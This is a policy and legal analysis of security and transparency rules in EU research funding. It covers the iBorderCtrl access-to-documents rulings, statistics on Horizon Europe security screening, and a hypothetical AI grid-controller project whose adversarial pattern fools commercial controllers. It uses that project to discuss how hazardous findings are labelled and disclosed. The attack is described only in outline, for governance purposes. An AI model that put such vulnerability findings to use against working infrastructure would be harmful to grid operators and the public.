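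#### What the General Court decided in 2021

The judges read the documents themselves and divided them much more finely than the agency had.

| Documents | REA's decision | General Court's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Two ethics reports and a legal review | Refused | REA could withhold the assessment of the project's own technology, but not the general discussion of law and ethics |
| Appointment of the ethics adviser | Refused | REA's reason did not fit the document |
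| Requirements analysis and system architecture | Refused | REA could withhold the technical design, but not border procedures or the general state of the technology |
| Report on data collection devices | Partly released | REA could withhold the members' recommendations, but not descriptions of products on the market |
| Two communication plans | Partly released | REA could withhold the approach to commercial partners, but not most of the other publicity plans |
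| Quality plan and four progress reports | Refused | REA could withhold all of them |

The court also found that REA had failed to deal with Breyer's request for documents about the project's approval. It annulled the faulty parts of the decision but left the agency to decide which passages to release.

REA seems not to have looked very closely at the ethics adviser's file. The agency had described it as an ethical and legal assessment of the technology, but it contained the adviser's CV and a letter accepting the job.

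The court also rejected the argument about reputation, at least for the general parts of the ethics and legal reports. REA had not explained how disclosure would harm anyone's reputation. The project's purpose was already public, so the fact that such a system raises ethical concerns was not a trade secret.

Breyer lost on his broader claim that the public interest outweighed the commercial interests. The court accepted that people have an interest in debating whether they want such technology and whether public money should pay for it. But iBorderCtrl was only a research project, and in the court's view people could hold this debate using the results the consortium had to publish anyway.

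This part of the reasoning is weak because the duty to publish results has its own exception for legitimate interests, which gives the consortium a large say in what the public gets to read. People who want to know whether a lie detector is acceptable may need the assessment that its developers would prefer to withhold.

#### What the Court of Justice decided in 2023

Breyer appealed in case C-135/22 P. He no longer disputed that the remaining documents contained commercial information, but he denied that this outweighed the public interest. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023. According to *Breyer Case*, a summary by the law firm deBandt, the Court held that EU funding can create a genuine public interest in access but is too general a reason to override commercial interests.

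The Court of Justice also found two errors in the General Court's judgment. The General Court had counted access by EU institutions and member states towards meeting the public's interest, although these bodies must keep what they receive confidential. It had also relied on the participants' duty to respect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice said that this duty does not prove they have respected those rights, and cannot justify refusing documents that people need to check whether they have. Neither error changed the result, because the General Court had made both points only for completeness.

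Commentators drew different conclusions from the two rulings. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed the first ruling in *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*, but noted that it still protected some commercial interests. EU Reporter called that ruling a landmark for EU-funded security research. After the appeal, the trade publication Biometric Update ran a less favourable headline, *EU court rules research can be trade secret in lie detector biometrics*. The article reports that Breyer claimed a qualified win because the lawsuits had forced the release of more information. It also reports Breyer's view that, under the rulings, only the tools and technologies developed in a project can be trade secrets. That view understates what can be withheld, since the General Court also protected the quality plan, the progress reports and the approach to commercial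 partners.

### Commercial secrecy and secrecy about hazards

REA did not base its decision on a danger to border security, although it perhaps could have. A smuggler who knew exactly which facial movements the system measured might have practised controlling them. Regulation 1049/2001 has a separate exception for public security, which, unlike the commercial exception, cannot be overridden by the public interest. If REA had used it convincingly, Breyer's arguments about democratic debate would have been much weaker.

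If the example partners marked D4 as sensitive for purely commercial reasons, someone requesting a report about it could argue that the public interest in disclosure was stronger. A well-founded security reason would protect the report better. The danger is that officials and consortia will learn to give security reasons for documents that are merely embarrassing, and an outsider who cannot read the documents will struggle to tell whether those reasons are genuine.

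Breyer also argued for openness on security grounds, claiming that people can use an information system safely only if others can inspect its code and test it for weaknesses. The General Court treated this as an argument about whether the members had commercial interests worth protecting, and found that they did. It did not decide whether openness makes a system safer, which is the question the partners face with D4.

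#### A label is not enough

The ruling on confidentiality labels probably applies most widely. In 12 of the 14 disputed documents, the label came from the grant agreement, so the parties had chosen it before the consortium wrote the documents. The General Court held that such a label indicates sensitive content but cannot by itself justify refusing to release a document. REA still has to read the document and consider releasing part of it. The court thought this case-by-case check also answered REA's worry about discouraging researchers.

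The same approach would help someone requesting the sensitive deliverables of GuardAI, the EU project on AI in drones and vehicles. The review of existing research and the general parts of the legal and ethical analysis resemble material that REA could not withhold. The system architecture would be harder to get. The project handbook might be too, even though it looks harmless, because the court protected iBorderCtrl's quality plan in full. The funding body could also raise security reasons absent from the iBorderCtrl case.

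The right of access covers only documents that an EU body holds. If the example partners send HaDEA, their funding body, a report about D4 but keep the weights on their own computers, nobody can use this regulation to obtain the weights. The regulation is therefore more useful for finding out how a project assessed its own risks than for obtaining its technology.

Getting documents through the courts is also slow. The General Court ruled more than three years after Breyer's request, long after iBorderCtrl's planned three years had ended, and the appeal took almost two more years. The passages were released too late for anyone to use them to influence the research.

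Someone may also recover the hidden text in a partly released document. During the case, Breyer uncovered the blacked-out text in one of the communication plans and published the whole document on his website. The General Court criticised him for not waiting for its decision and made him pay the resulting costs. The hidden passages concerned publicity and business contacts, so the damage was limited. If an agency made the same redaction mistake with a report on weaknesses in a working AI system, attackers could exploit those weaknesses before the operator had time to fix them.

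## How many proposals are flagged, and what the check costs

The only programme-wide figures on the security check come from the European Commission's annual report on 2023. The Commission screened 118 proposals that year, up from 68 in 2022, and 20 of the 118 went on to security scrutiny by national experts. Court cases and document requests each concern a single project, so they are little help in judging how often the check affects research.

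There seem to be no later figures. The European Commission's reports on 2024 and 2025 don't give the number of proposals screened, though the report on 2024 describes a new Council recommendation on research security and joint risk assessments of four technologies, including AI. The programme's mid-term review, the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025), has a section on the ethics appraisal but none on the security appraisal.

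### What the 118 proposals have in common

Screening applies only to proposals from unflagged topics. According to *Security Appraisal in HE* (2021), a set of webinar slides, the Commission's home affairs department (DG HOME) screens every proposal that the funding body has pre-screened, so the number pre-screened should also be 118. In all the other proposals from unflagged topics that were in line for funding, the applicants answered no to every security question and nobody at the funding body disagreed.

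The Commission does not publish how many of the 118 came from its staff's own suspicions. That number is needed to judge whether pre-screening works. If it were 30, the staff would be catching many risks that applicants had overlooked. If it were zero, the procedure for unflagged topics would depend entirely on what applicants choose to declare.

In the 2023 figures, DG HOME let 98 of the 118 proposals go ahead without scrutiny and sent the other 20, about 17%, to the national experts. Answering yes is therefore less risky for applicants than they might fear.

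The number of screened proposals rose by 74% between 2022 and 2023. Growth in the programme could explain this only if the Commission had also signed 74% more grants, or almost 6,800 in 2023. It signed fewer than 4,500 in each of the next two years, so applicants or staff probably became more willing to report problems.

### Rates for 2023

The European Commission had signed 10,674 grants by the end of 2023, but the annual report does not give the number signed in that year alone. The Commission cannot have signed many of them in 2021, because the programme's legal basis dates from April 2021 and a grant takes about eight months from deadline to signature. If it signed half of them in 2023, screening affected 2.2% of that year's grants and scrutiny 0.4%. The table compares this estimate with alternatives.

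| Compared with | Number | Screened (118) | Scrutinised (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the grants signed by the end of 2023 | 5,337 | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Grants signed in 2024 | 4,474 | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Half of the proposals selected by the end of 2023 | 5,513 | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| A third of the eligible proposals from 2021 to 2023 | 21,299 | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The first three rows are more informative because officials review only proposals that are in line for funding. The last row is closer to the chance that a newly submitted proposal will be screened, since most proposals fail for other reasons.

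All these rates are rough. The Commission counted proposals, some of which may never have become grants. According to *Secure Societies SC7 Calls 2019*, the national experts in Horizon 2020's security calls also examined proposals on the reserve list, which are funded only if others drop out. The years also do not match exactly, since a proposal that DG HOME screened in November 2023 would normally have led to a grant in 2024. But these problems are too small to move the screening rate far from 2% or 3%.

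#### The missing flagged topics

A bigger problem with the scrutiny rate is that it may leave out proposals under flagged topics. These proposals skip the screening, so if the 20 are part of the 118, as the Commission's wording implies, the 20 include none of them.

The size of the civil security cluster supports this reading. It had 100 signed grants by the end of 2023, or about 50 a year. Misiak told applicants in March 2026 that most of the cluster's topics are flagged. If that was already true in 2023, more than 25 successful proposals from this cluster alone would have gone to the experts that year, so a total of 20 would be too low.

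If between half and all of the cluster's grants came from flagged topics, they add 25 to 50 proposals to the 20. The total is then 45 to 70, or roughly 1% of the grants signed in 2023. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because the Commission also flags topics outside the cluster. Martínez-Garcia mentions quantum technology and some space calls in *Security Scrutiny and Classified Information in Horizon Europe proposals*.

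Even 70 proposals a year would be a light load for the 58 experts in the scrutiny group. If each proposal had partners from eight countries and one expert from each country read it, each expert would read about ten a year. A shortage of experts is therefore unlikely to be why so few proposals reach them.

#### More ethics conditions than security reviews

The ethics review affects many more projects than the security check. The European Commission counted 14,969 funded projects that had completed an ethics assessment by January 2025, and 1,406 of them (9.4%) had received specific conditions. Even if security scrutiny reaches 1% of grants, ethics experts impose conditions about nine times as often as security experts review a proposal.

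Under Horizon 2020, 55% of projects received ethics conditions. The Commission deliberately reduced this share by concentrating on serious or complex cases. It has noticed no increase in incidents since, but admits it cannot assess the quality of the ethics appraisals because nobody monitors them.

The security figures are open to the same doubt. The published numbers don't show whether a scrutiny rate of 1% means that the Commission picks out the few dangerous projects and leaves the rest alone, or that many teams with dangerous results answer no and nobody notices.

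### A range for AI safety and robustness projects

There seems to be no published figure for AI projects. The Commission does not break down the 118 or the 20 by subject, so anywhere from none to all of the 20 could have been AI projects.

For a single project, the chance of scrutiny depends mostly on the topic and on the applicants' answers:

| Situation | Chance of scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Unflagged topic, and AI teams declare risks as rarely as other applicants | About 0.4% |
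| Unflagged topic, and every AI team declares a risk | About 17% |
| Flagged topic | 100%, if the proposal is in line for funding |

The 17% in the second row assumes that DG HOME treats AI proposals like the others it screened in 2023. That figure may be too low for projects that test real installations. The example project would report the weaknesses of a working power-grid controller, so its chance of being flagged should be well above 17%. The figure may be too high for a team that studies attacks only on small models it has trained itself.

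For AI robustness projects under unflagged topics, the published figures only narrow the share that is flagged to between 0.4% and 17%. Almost all of this roughly 40-fold difference comes from whether the researchers themselves see a risk, and little of it from how dangerous their results are.

The range can also be checked against the digital cluster, which had signed 891 grants by the end of 2023, or roughly 450 a year. Even if all 20 scrutinised proposals had come from this cluster, they would have equalled less than 5% of its grants. The rate could be higher for AI robustness projects, which are a small part of the cluster, but most of the cluster's research never reached the national experts through screening.

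### The Joint Research Centre's count of dual-use projects

The Joint Research Centre looked for dual-use research in Horizon 2020 by examining project records rather than relying on applicants' answers. Bordin and colleagues started with the 16,928 projects that CORDIS contained on 23 May 2018. They searched for 34 keywords, such as "cyber", "border", "explosive" and "threat", which left 5,451 projects. A group of three reviewers then examined each one, mainly by reading its stated objective, and kept 349 that concerned security or defence.

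The reviewers then compared the 349 projects with a list of 167 "innovation fields", which an earlier study had identified as areas where new products would meet both a market demand and a need of the armed forces. They matched 299 projects to at least one field. They added ten others that had clear dual-use potential but fitted none of the fields, mainly projects on peacekeeping, forensics and external security. These 309 projects were 89% of the security and defence projects and 1.8% of all projects in the database.

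#### Why self-declaration misses projects

Horizon 2020's ethics form used export law's definition of dual-use, so a team whose work involved no controlled item could truthfully answer no, even if an army would have wanted to use the results. Bordin and colleagues therefore expected the declarations to miss such projects.

Their argument is based on the definition, not on a count of declarations, so it is a good reason to expect missing projects but does not show how many there were.

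Horizon Europe's security form has a different weakness. It includes a direct question about misuse for crime or terrorism, so applicants no longer need to know export law. But they have to imagine how a criminal would use their work, which is hard for people who see themselves as defenders.

#### Why dual-use potential is not hazard

Not all of the 309 projects are dangerous. The largest group, with 58 projects, worked on better encryption. Another 49 worked on protecting critical infrastructure, and 47 on protecting computers and online identities. Infrastructure protection includes blast-resistant concrete, which an army could use for its bases, but a terrorist would gain very little from reading how to make it.

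Bordin and colleagues were looking for opportunities to help security and defence programmes share results and avoid paying twice for the same research, so a high count was good news for them. A count of hazards would leave out the concrete, and it might include a method for making a hospital's AI misread scans, which would be of little use to an army. It is a coincidence that the JRC's 1.8% is so close to the 2.2% screening rate.

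The study is an even poorer guide to AI. None of the 34 keywords refers to AI, so a project on fooling image-recognition systems would have entered the sample only if its description contained a word such as "security" or "protection". The reviewers also excluded projects purely about safety, which would have removed most research on accidental AI failures. Several of the fields they found, such as recognising people and events or detecting suspicious activity online, now rely heavily on AI, but none is about attacks on AI itself.

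The Commission could still borrow the method. A few reviewers who know machine learning could read a sample of funded AI proposals whose applicants answered no to every security question, and count the proposals where at least one answer should have been yes. This would be manageable, because the digital cluster had signed only 1,169 grants by the end of 2025, compared with the 5,451 projects that the Joint Research Centre examined. The reviewers would need the full proposals, since applicants rarely mention in a public summary that their project will produce a list of working attacks. The count would provide the first real estimate of how many risks the self-assessment misses.

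### Does the check delay grants?

The target is to sign grants within 245 days of the deadline for proposals. According to the interim evaluation, Horizon Europe averaged 240 days by January 2025, and the funding bodies had signed 77% of grants on time. Horizon 2020 was faster, with an average of 187 days and 90% signed on time. Part of this gap comes from special schemes for innovators and small companies. Without them, the averages are 241 days for Horizon Europe and 209 for Horizon 2020, which narrows the gap from 53 days to 32.

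The security check can explain very little of the slowdown. Screening and flagged topics together affected about 3% of the grants signed in 2023. To raise the whole programme's average by 32 days, each of those grants would have had to take about three years longer to sign.

A delay can still be serious for the projects concerned. Grants in the part of the programme that contains the thematic clusters take 244 days on average, one day less than the target, so a few weeks of discussion about restrictions could easily make a project late. Martínez-Garcia warns of delays under flagged topics but does not say how long they last, and there seems to be no separate average for proposals that went to scrutiny.

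Security clearances can add to the wait if a project will produce information at CONFIDENTIAL level or above. There seem to be no published figures for this delay either. If neither the Estonian institute nor the Austrian grid operator in the example project already had a clearance, the national authorities would largely determine the start date, and the Commission could do little to speed them up.

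Delays are a particular problem in AI research. Doctoral students and engineers who expected to start in September may accept other jobs by January. If the Austrian operator updates its controller in the meantime, the partners would have to redesign their tests before starting them.

### How much staff time does it take?

In the interim evaluation, the Commission asked applicants to compare the effort of preparing a proposal with their chances of success. 44% called the effort disproportionate and about a third called it proportionate. This may be weaker evidence of excessive paperwork than it first appears, because the answers also depend on the chances of success.

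These answers concern the whole application, including the scientific text, the budget and the search for partners. They also depend heavily on the success rate, because even a short form feels wasted to an applicant who expects to lose. When the question was about the project's complexity instead, 60% of applicants found the effort proportionate. The 44% therefore reflects criticism of competition for EU grants in general and is almost no evidence about the security form.

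#### The cost of ticking boxes

The evaluation allows a rough estimate of what the form costs. A typical coordinator spends 36 to 45 working days on a proposal and a typical partner 16 to 25. The Commission puts the average cost of a proposal at €21,000 to €32,000. A working day costs about €345, judging by the Commission's estimates of the time saved by simpler financial reporting.

If a team needs half an hour to fill in the security table, that costs about €22, or 0.1% of the cost of a proposal. For all 148,884 eligible proposals from 2021 to 2025, the total is about €3.2 million. The Commission expects applicants to spend €3.1 billion to €4.5 billion on proposals over the whole programme, so removing the table would not noticeably reduce their costs.

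Applying to a flagged topic costs more because every applicant also writes the longer security section. If this takes three days, it adds about €1,000, or 3% to 5% of the average cost of a proposal. If all the civil security cluster's topics had been flagged, its 1,350 unsuccessful teams from 2021 to 2025 would have spent about 4,000 working days on security sections, most of which the national experts would never have read. That time would have been wasted, although it is small compared with the time those teams spent on the rest of their proposals.

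#### The cost for a project with restrictions

The burden is heavier for the few projects that must handle classified information. *Secure Societies SC7 Calls 2019* advised Horizon 2020 applicants to set aside enough resources for security but did not say how much.

If, over three years, the example project's security officer spends one day in ten on the task and three advisory board members spend five days a year each, the work would take about 66 days and 45 days respectively. At €345 a day, this would cost roughly €38,000, just under 1% of the average grant for a project with several partners (about €4.2 million). The estimate leaves out the secure computer, the clearances, the travel to Estonia, and the time researchers lose when they cannot simply send a colleague a file.

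For comparison, the evaluation found that a typical project spends 6% to 10% of its budget on all administration. Security costs would add noticeably to this share, but the grant could pay for much of them if the partners had budgeted for them. A consortium that first hears about the restrictions after its proposal has been evaluated is worse off, because it has already planned how to spend the money.

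Experience would reduce these costs, but many participants have none. Bordin and colleagues found that 80% of the private companies in their 309 projects took part in only one, as did around 60% to 70% of other kinds of organisation. Most of these organisations would have to learn the security rules for one project and might never use them again.

### Partners who are never invited

Some consortia probably leave out a useful partner because they expect trouble with classified results. There seem to be no figures on this, and it would be very hard to measure, because if a consortium decides not to invite a Turkish university, the university's name never appears in the proposal and nobody at the Commission knows it was a candidate.

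Mistaken or outdated advice can make the problem worse. Martínez-Garcia told applicants in slides that most of the EU's agreements with other countries on classified information were still under negotiation and that the United Kingdom did not have one. The Commission's 2022 template, however, lists the United Kingdom as having one. A coordinator who relied on the slides after that could have needlessly kept a British AI group away from classified work, or not invited it at all.

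Consortia may also drop the risky part of their research before they apply. If the example partners removed D3, the report on the Austrian controller, they would avoid the clearances and the secure computer, but the operator would not learn how an attacker could defeat its system. This might be the security check's largest drawback, although nobody would count it as one.

### The case for a short form

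The Commission's best defence of the procedure is that most applicants have very little to do, since they only fill in the yes/no table. About 98% of successful proposals under unflagged topics seem to pass without any security review.

The alternative would be to drop the universal form and check only proposals under flagged topics. If the half-hour estimate is right, this would save applicants around €640,000 worth of time a year, but the national experts would not have seen the 20 proposals from 2023. On these figures, applicants together spend about €32,000 worth of time for each additional proposal the experts examine. That seems reasonable if the experts prevent even one working attack on a power grid from appearing online every few years.

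The Commission has not published how many of the 20 proposals ended with no concern, how many received restrictions, and how many it refused to fund, so it is unknown whether the universal form is worth the work. If the experts restricted something in 15 of them, the form would require little work for the protection it provides. If they found no concern in 19, applicants would be filling in about 30,000 forms a year to catch a single project. The Commission could publish these totals without revealing anything about an individual proposal.

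## A hazardous finding made halfway through a project

The published figures on security checks count only proposals, so they leave out any danger that appears after the research has begun, when the national experts have already given their opinion.

In a safer version of the example project, the partners have dropped D3, the report on the Austrian operator's controller, and test an invented controller on an invented grid. The experts found no security concern, so the grant agreement has no security section. In the second year, a doctoral student at the Estonian institute notices that one small pattern of altered readings fools every version of the controller, including the hardened one. The student tries the pattern on trial copies of three commercial controllers, and all three disconnect a healthy line. The three come from different manufacturers but were built on the same openly available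 AI model, and grid operators in several countries already use them.

### Whom the partners have to tell

Horizon 2020 had a rule for changes of this kind. A clause in Law Insider's *of Model Grant Agreement Sample Clauses* required the coordinator, the partner that leads the project, to inform the Commission immediately of any change in the "security context" and to request an amendment if necessary. Article 13 of the Horizon Europe agreement covers confidentiality and security but has no such sentence.

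The partners would have to rely on the general duties to inform in Article 19. They must tell the funding body immediately about events that are likely to affect or delay the project, and about circumstances that affect the decision to award the grant. The student's finding probably meets both tests, because it may delay the methods paper (D1) and because the experts cleared the project expecting nothing dangerous from it. But a researcher could easily fail to connect the article with a laboratory result, since it mostly brings to mind events like a partner's bankruptcy or a change of owner.

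The Dutch university, as coordinator, should therefore inform HaDEA, the funding body. Neither article requires the university to warn the three manufacturers, the grid operators or a national cybersecurity authority, although they are the ones who can reduce the danger.

The European Commission's *Potential misuse of research* (2021) offers little help at this stage. Both of its examples, the airport study and an extinct virus recreated in a laboratory, concern finished results, but its instructions are for people still preparing a proposal. They should ask what would happen if their results fell into the wrong hands, and whether any risk will outlast the project. These are good questions for planning, but the note has no procedure for a team that discovers a risk later. By the second year, it is too late for some of the suggested precautions, such as using dummy data, though the partners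 can still limit access, publish only part of the results and get clearances for staff.

### Whether publication has to wait

The agreement does not require the partners to delay publication. Article 13 protects only material that somebody has "identified as sensitive in writing", and nobody has yet labelled this finding. The European Commission's *AGA — Annotated Grant Agreement* (2025) advises partners to treat security-sensitive information as sensitive, so they can label the finding themselves on the day they make it.

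The label they choose also determines how easily they can warn other people.

| Status of the finding | Who may see it | Can the partners warn a manufacturer? | Penalty under Article 13 for posting it online |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | Anyone | Yes | None |
| Sensitive | Project staff who need it and have a duty of confidentiality, and EU institutions | Yes, if the parties to the grant agree | Grant reduction or other measures |
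| Sensitive for security reasons | The consortium, the funding body and listed organisations | Yes, with the funding body's written approval | Grant reduction or other measures |
| Classified | Organisations listed in the classification guide | Only with written approval, and with a facility clearance from CONFIDENTIAL upwards | Grant reduction or other measures, including termination |

The second row needs an agreement because the parties may use sensitive information only to carry out the grant unless they agree otherwise, and warning a manufacturer is arguably outside that purpose. When the partners apply the label, they should get HaDEA's written agreement to such warnings.

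An ordinary sensitive label lasts for the rest of the project and at least five years afterwards. A partner can ask for longer, but must explain why. Grid equipment often stays in service for more than five years, so the partners may need an extension if the manufacturers cannot repair the older controllers.

#### A preprint posted before anyone asks

The student could post a preprint the same evening. This would break the 15-day notice rule, but a doctoral student may not realise that the rule covers preprints, and nobody has to check the paper for hazards.

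The partners cannot fix the mistake by adding a label afterwards, because under Article 13 the duty of confidentiality ends once the information has become public without a breach of that duty.

The best suggestion in the Commission's misuse note for handling such a finding is to publish only part of the results. For this to work, the partners would have to agree at the start of the project that nobody posts a paper, program or dataset about attacks until someone outside the immediate team has read it. This might delay each paper by a few days, which seems acceptable in a project whose purpose is to find attacks.

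### Reclassifying an output by amendment

Suppose the student waits, and the partners want to restrict D1 because it now describes the weakness. The dissemination level is part of the grant agreement, so they need an amendment:

1. The Dutch university describes the problem to HaDEA, without including the working attack, and requests the change.
2. DG HOME assesses the request with the project officer and the Security Advisory Board, if there is one.
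3. HaDEA accepts or rejects the amendment. If the partners propose classification, the European Commission's 2021 decision on classified grants also requires the responsible official to seek advice from the Commission's security authority.
4. The partners apply the new level to the output and to any drafts that contain the same information.

Under Article 39 of the agreement, the side that receives an amendment request normally has 45 days to answer. The partners can keep the finding to themselves during this time, but they are obliged to do so only if they have labelled it.

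The Commission's slides of November 2025 mention no role for national experts in assessing amendments. HaDEA says that the security authorities of the participating countries decide which parts of a project need protection, but it says this when describing the check on proposals. DG HOME may well consult national experts about a serious finding. If it doesn't, a weakness discovered in the second year will get a narrower review than one the partners predicted in their proposal.

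Partners can fairly easily limit who reads an output, because the European Commission's security template lets them change the list of restricted outputs during the project with the funding body's approval. The example consortium should name the three manufacturers as readers from the beginning.

Classification is much harder to add. *Chapter 6 Industrial Security*, part of the Commission's 2015 decision on classified information, allows additions to the classification guide during a grant, but this project has no guide. The partners would have to create one, accept the standard security conditions, and appoint a security officer and an advisory board, none of which they budgeted for. They would also have to trace every copy of the finding, including those in chat messages, experiment logs and the university's backups. If HaDEA classified the finding as CONFIDENTIAL, the student who made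 it would need a security clearance to keep working on it.

#### Reviewers without AI expertise

Whoever assesses the request has to understand why an attack on one model also works on others. The European Commission's Programme Guide requires only the advisory board's members to know the security issues in the project's field. It does not require Commission staff or the national experts to know about AI.

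A reviewer without this knowledge could mistakenly dismiss the finding as academic because the project uses an invented grid, or classify it out of caution and make it harder for the manufacturers to learn about the fault. The misuse note recommends a board of experts from different backgrounds who do not manage the research. That is good advice for a consortium, and the Commission could apply it to its own reviews by asking an independent AI specialist to work with DG HOME's staff on difficult cases.

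#### Checks that the Commission starts itself

The Commission's Programme Guide allows the Commission or the funding body to carry out security checks during or after a project "where appropriate", so the Commission does not have to wait for a request. The guide does not describe how they would carry out these checks.

The guide has far more detail about ethics. Experts who review a proposal can mark the project for a later check, and Commission staff can also start one. A project officer or ethics officer may do a simple check, while up to five outside experts can do a full review, with a meeting in Brussels or a site visit. The Commission could copy much of this for security. The national experts could then clear the example project on condition that someone checks its results after 18 months, which would suit research whose dangers are hard to predict.

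### A project with no security officer or advisory board

The template requires a security officer and an advisory board only if the project involves classified information. The national experts can recommend a board in other cases, but they had no reason to do so for the example project. So no rule makes anyone on the project responsible for looking for hazardous results.

The misuse note sensibly invites any applicant with concerns about misuse to consider appointing an officer, a board or both. The consortium could still do this in the second year. Someone from a grid operator, a researcher who knows attacks on AI, and a member of a national cyber incident team would make a useful board.

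A board can propose measures against misuse but cannot impose them. Its formal task also covers only deliverables, and the student's finding may stay in log files and draft slides for months before it appears in one. The consortium should therefore ask its board to read preprints and code releases as well.

A security officer would be of limited help because the role covers only classified information. The partners would need to extend it to cover unexpected hazards.

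### Penalties for a breach

If a partner breaks its confidentiality or security duties, the funding body can reduce the grant. It can also use the other measures in the agreement's chapter on non-compliance, which include rejecting costs, suspending payments, ending a partner's participation, terminating the whole grant and claiming damages. In the most serious cases, the EU can exclude an organisation from future funding or impose a financial penalty. For classified work, failing to meet the standard security conditions may be enough to terminate the grant.

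These penalties apply only where a duty already exists. If the student posts an unlabelled finding, HaDEA might complain that the partners failed to report it or notify each other, but it could not treat the post as a breach of Article 13. If the partners label the finding and someone then leaks it, they risk losing part of the grant, so a team that carefully labels its findings takes on more legal risk than one that does not.

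The Commission could reduce this imbalance by restoring the Horizon 2020 duty to report changes in the security context and stating that it applies to every project, whether or not the researchers had used a label. Cautious universities might then report every successful attack on a small test model, so the duty would need a threshold, such as evidence that the attack works on a system in use.

### Research that continues after a refusal

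A grant agreement does not bind a team that never signed one. If the national experts find a proposal too sensitive, the EU withholds its money, but no rule in the funding programme prevents the researchers from looking for another funder or continuing with their university's own budget.

Applicants who lose the grant because they are not equipped for classified work can still do the same research on ordinary computers, with no restrictions on publication and no funding body to inform. If the reasons for the refusal are classified, they may not even know which part of the plan worried the experts.

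The misuse note reminds applicants that they must comply with international, EU and national laws on misuse, and mentions export controls as a possible precaution. Those laws still apply after a refusal. They could stop the team from sending some software abroad, but not necessarily from publishing a paper. The experts' home authorities may also be able to contact the researchers, although the Programme Guide provides no procedure for this.

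Giving the Commission power over research it does not fund would be hard to justify. When the reasons for a rejection are not classified, the Commission could at least offer the applicants a confidential conversation about safer ways to do the work. For many teams, losing the money will end the project anyway, since few universities can replace a grant of several million euros.

### Why real cases would be hard to find

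An outsider could easily miss that a project restricted a result partway through. If a consortium changes a report from public to sensitive, CORDIS never links to it. Someone could save a project's list of outputs in the first year and compare it with the final list, but this would not show the reason for a new "sensitive" label.

The tasks listed in the Commission's slides for this area include changes in classification level, access to outputs, and revisions after a project has ended. The Commission evidently expects such requests, but the slides do not give a number. A lack of known cases would therefore be poor evidence that researchers rarely make hazardous discoveries or rarely hide them. The Commission could publish the number of security amendments each year without naming the projects.

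### Coordinated disclosure under EU cybersecurity law

Software researchers handle dangerous findings through a well-established process called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports a fault privately to the manufacturer, the two agree on a publication date, and the finder publishes once users have had time to install a fix.

The NIS 2 Directive, an EU cybersecurity law from 2022, supports this practice. Each member state must name a national incident response team as coordinator. The coordinator can identify and contact the manufacturers, help the person who found the fault, and negotiate the timetable when a fault affects several products. People can also ask to report anonymously.

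The directive fits the example much better than the grant agreement does. The Estonian institute could report the weakness to the Estonian coordinator, which would contact all three manufacturers and the teams in other countries. However, the directive does not require researchers to report, so the student could still publish first.

The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the security of digital products, requires manufacturers to have a policy for coordinated disclosure. Under reporting rules due to apply from September 2026, they must also give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a fault in their product. A successful test by a friendly researcher does not normally trigger that deadline.

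The two systems can conflict. Article 13 allows confidential information to be disclosed when a law requires it, but the institute's report to the coordinator would be voluntary. If HaDEA had already restricted the finding for security reasons, the institute would need written approval before reporting it. It would be safer for the institute to contact the coordinator before requesting the restriction, or to list the coordinator as a permitted reader in the request.

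Coordinated disclosure also assumes that somebody can repair the fault fairly quickly. Here the weakness comes from a model that all three companies have built on. They may have to retrain their controllers or add a separate safety check, and the coordinator may not know about other companies that use the same model. A fixed publication date could arrive long before most of the systems are safe.

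### Two AI companies and a weakness in cryptography

A recent case outside EU funding shows how developers can handle a general weakness without publishing the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two American AI companies, announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The faults are in the underlying mathematics rather than in one company's product, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

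The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did warn the public to move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. Both companies had expected moving their own systems to take several years, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

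Anthropic had been much more open about earlier results. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. The difference suggests that the company publishes attacks in detail when they are of scientific interest and withholds details when they threaten working systems. By that standard, the Estonian student could publish the attack on the invented controller but should withhold the pattern that defeats the commercial ones, and the student can't do both because the pattern is the same.

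#### Goldwasser's case for careful disclosure

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports withholding details while defenders assess a threat and prepare a response, but distinguishes this from slowing the research itself. Cryptography has become strong because people keep trying to break it and other experts check their work. Goldwasser also argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

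The companies' announcement gives this last argument some support, since two rivals separately found weaknesses within a few months, though they do not say whether these were the same weaknesses. Goldwasser has a commercial interest as a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, but the argument does not depend on it. The US government's position is less clear. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency disputes accounts that it had asked AI companies to pause their research on breaking encryption.

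Under Goldwasser's distinction, the student in the example project would keep studying the weakness while the partners delayed publishing the details. HaDEA should be careful not to stop the experiments, because the manufacturers need to know how the attack works before they can defend against it. Classification could stop the experiments in practice if the student lost access.

The comparison is limited because cryptographers already have replacement standards that the newly found weaknesses do not affect. The companies could therefore tell people what to do without explaining the attack, but the partners in the example have no tested replacement to recommend. If the partners announce only that several grid controllers share a serious weakness, attackers may start looking for it before operators have any defence.

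Keeping the methods secret in the cryptography case also prevents independent researchers from checking how serious the weaknesses are. The two companies can choose how long to withhold the methods, but a Horizon Europe consortium has a contractual duty to share its results as soon as feasible. It should therefore agree with HaDEA on a date for reviewing the delay, even if the manufacturers are not yet ready for full publication.

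## The civil-only rule and the move towards dual-use funding

The example consortium can apply for its grant because it wants to protect civil power grids. If its stated aim were to protect an army's power supply, most of Horizon Europe would be closed to it, however harmless its results. The EU made a first exception to this civil-only rule in December 2025 and is negotiating a successor programme that would relax the rule much further.

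### What the rule forbids

Article 7(1) of the Horizon Europe regulation requires research under the programme to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". The rule applies to a project's aims, so a consortium can develop something that an army might later want, but it cannot propose to develop a weapon or adapt a civil tool to an army's needs.

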